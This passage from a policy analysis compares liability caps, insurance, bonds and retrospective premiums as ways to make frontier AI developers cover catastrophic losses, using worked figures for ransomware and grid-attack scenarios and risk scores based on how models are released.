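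| Who decides | The legislature, through the rate | Insurers, and whoever defines "reasonable" | The regulator's engineers | The regulator and its modellers |
| How it is updated | A new rate whenever the technology changes | When insurers offer more | When the plan or prices change | A new calculation for each major model |
| How firms can game it | Moving work into compute that does not count | Calling offers unreasonable, or buying narrow cover | Understating the copies or the work | Disputing scenarios and overstating safeguards |
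| What it leaves uncovered | Danger that grows faster than the measure | Losses above the insurers' limit, and excluded causes | Harm to outsiders | Unlisted disasters, and those rarer than the threshold |

The job estimate is the most reliable of the four methods, but it covers the smallest part of the problem. The modelled accident is the only method based on the danger, but it is also the easiest to dispute, and a company with $20 billion in revenue can afford to dispute it for years.

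### Combining the methods

The law on commercial launches already combines a modelled accident with a cap based on the insurance available on the market. This would work poorly if applied to the developer. At a threshold of 1 in 100 or stricter, the model gives at least $3 billion, while insurers would sell perhaps $500 million of cover, so the cap would always set the amount. The regulator would spend years on a model that had no effect on the requirement, although the work might still help insurers set premiums.

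Adding the $120 million bond to a $500 million liability policy is easier. A developer could obtain both, and they pay for different things. Together they would cost the developer about $31 million to $52 million a year. However, the policy would cover only a sixth of the losses from the ransomware scenario and about 1% of those from the grid attack. Lawmakers might also believe they had dealt with the problem because they had required everything the market could supply.

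Retrospective premiums cover more of the losses. In this design, a compute threshold would decide which companies take part, the market test would set the primary layer, and each company's revenue would set its share of a further $15 billion. The ransomware victims could collect the full $3 billion, with the insurer paying $500 million and the six companies sharing the rest. The developer's share would be about $280 million. After the grid attack, victims could collect $15.5 billion of their $40 billion in losses.

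If liability were capped, as it is for reactors, victims could not claim the remaining $24.5 billion from the companies. Without a cap, the developer would still owe that amount and could pay it from its $30 billion in cash, unless lenders and suppliers had already taken the money. This is a strong reason to leave out the cap, even though a cap might make the companies more willing to join.

Shares based on revenue also favour the company whose model is hardest to control. If the smallest of the six, with $1 billion in revenue, published its model's weights, it would owe only about $80 million after a disaster caused by that model. The other five would pay nearly all the rest.

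A risk model could divide the $15 billion more fairly even if it could not determine how large the total should be. An error in the estimated cost of cybercrime, for example, would raise or lower every company's modelled harm by the same proportion, so the shares would stay the same. Suppose the regulator scores each company by how it releases its model, giving 1 to each of three companies with public access, 0.2 to each of two with vetted customers, and 3 to the company that publishes its weights. The companies with public access would owe $2.3 billion each, the ones with vetted customers $0.5 billion each, and the publisher $7 billion.

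The scores are the weakest part of this design because they rely on estimates of how release conditions affect harm. Anterola and colleagues say the evidence behind their model is weakest there and strongest for the total cost of cybercrime. A company with $1 billion in revenue also could not pay $7 billion. It would have to find a guarantor or stop publishing its weights, so the scores could amount to a ban on open-weight models without a debate about whether to ban them. A regulator could avoid this by letting the scores raise or lower a revenue-based share by no more than half, but the company would then owe at most $125 million.
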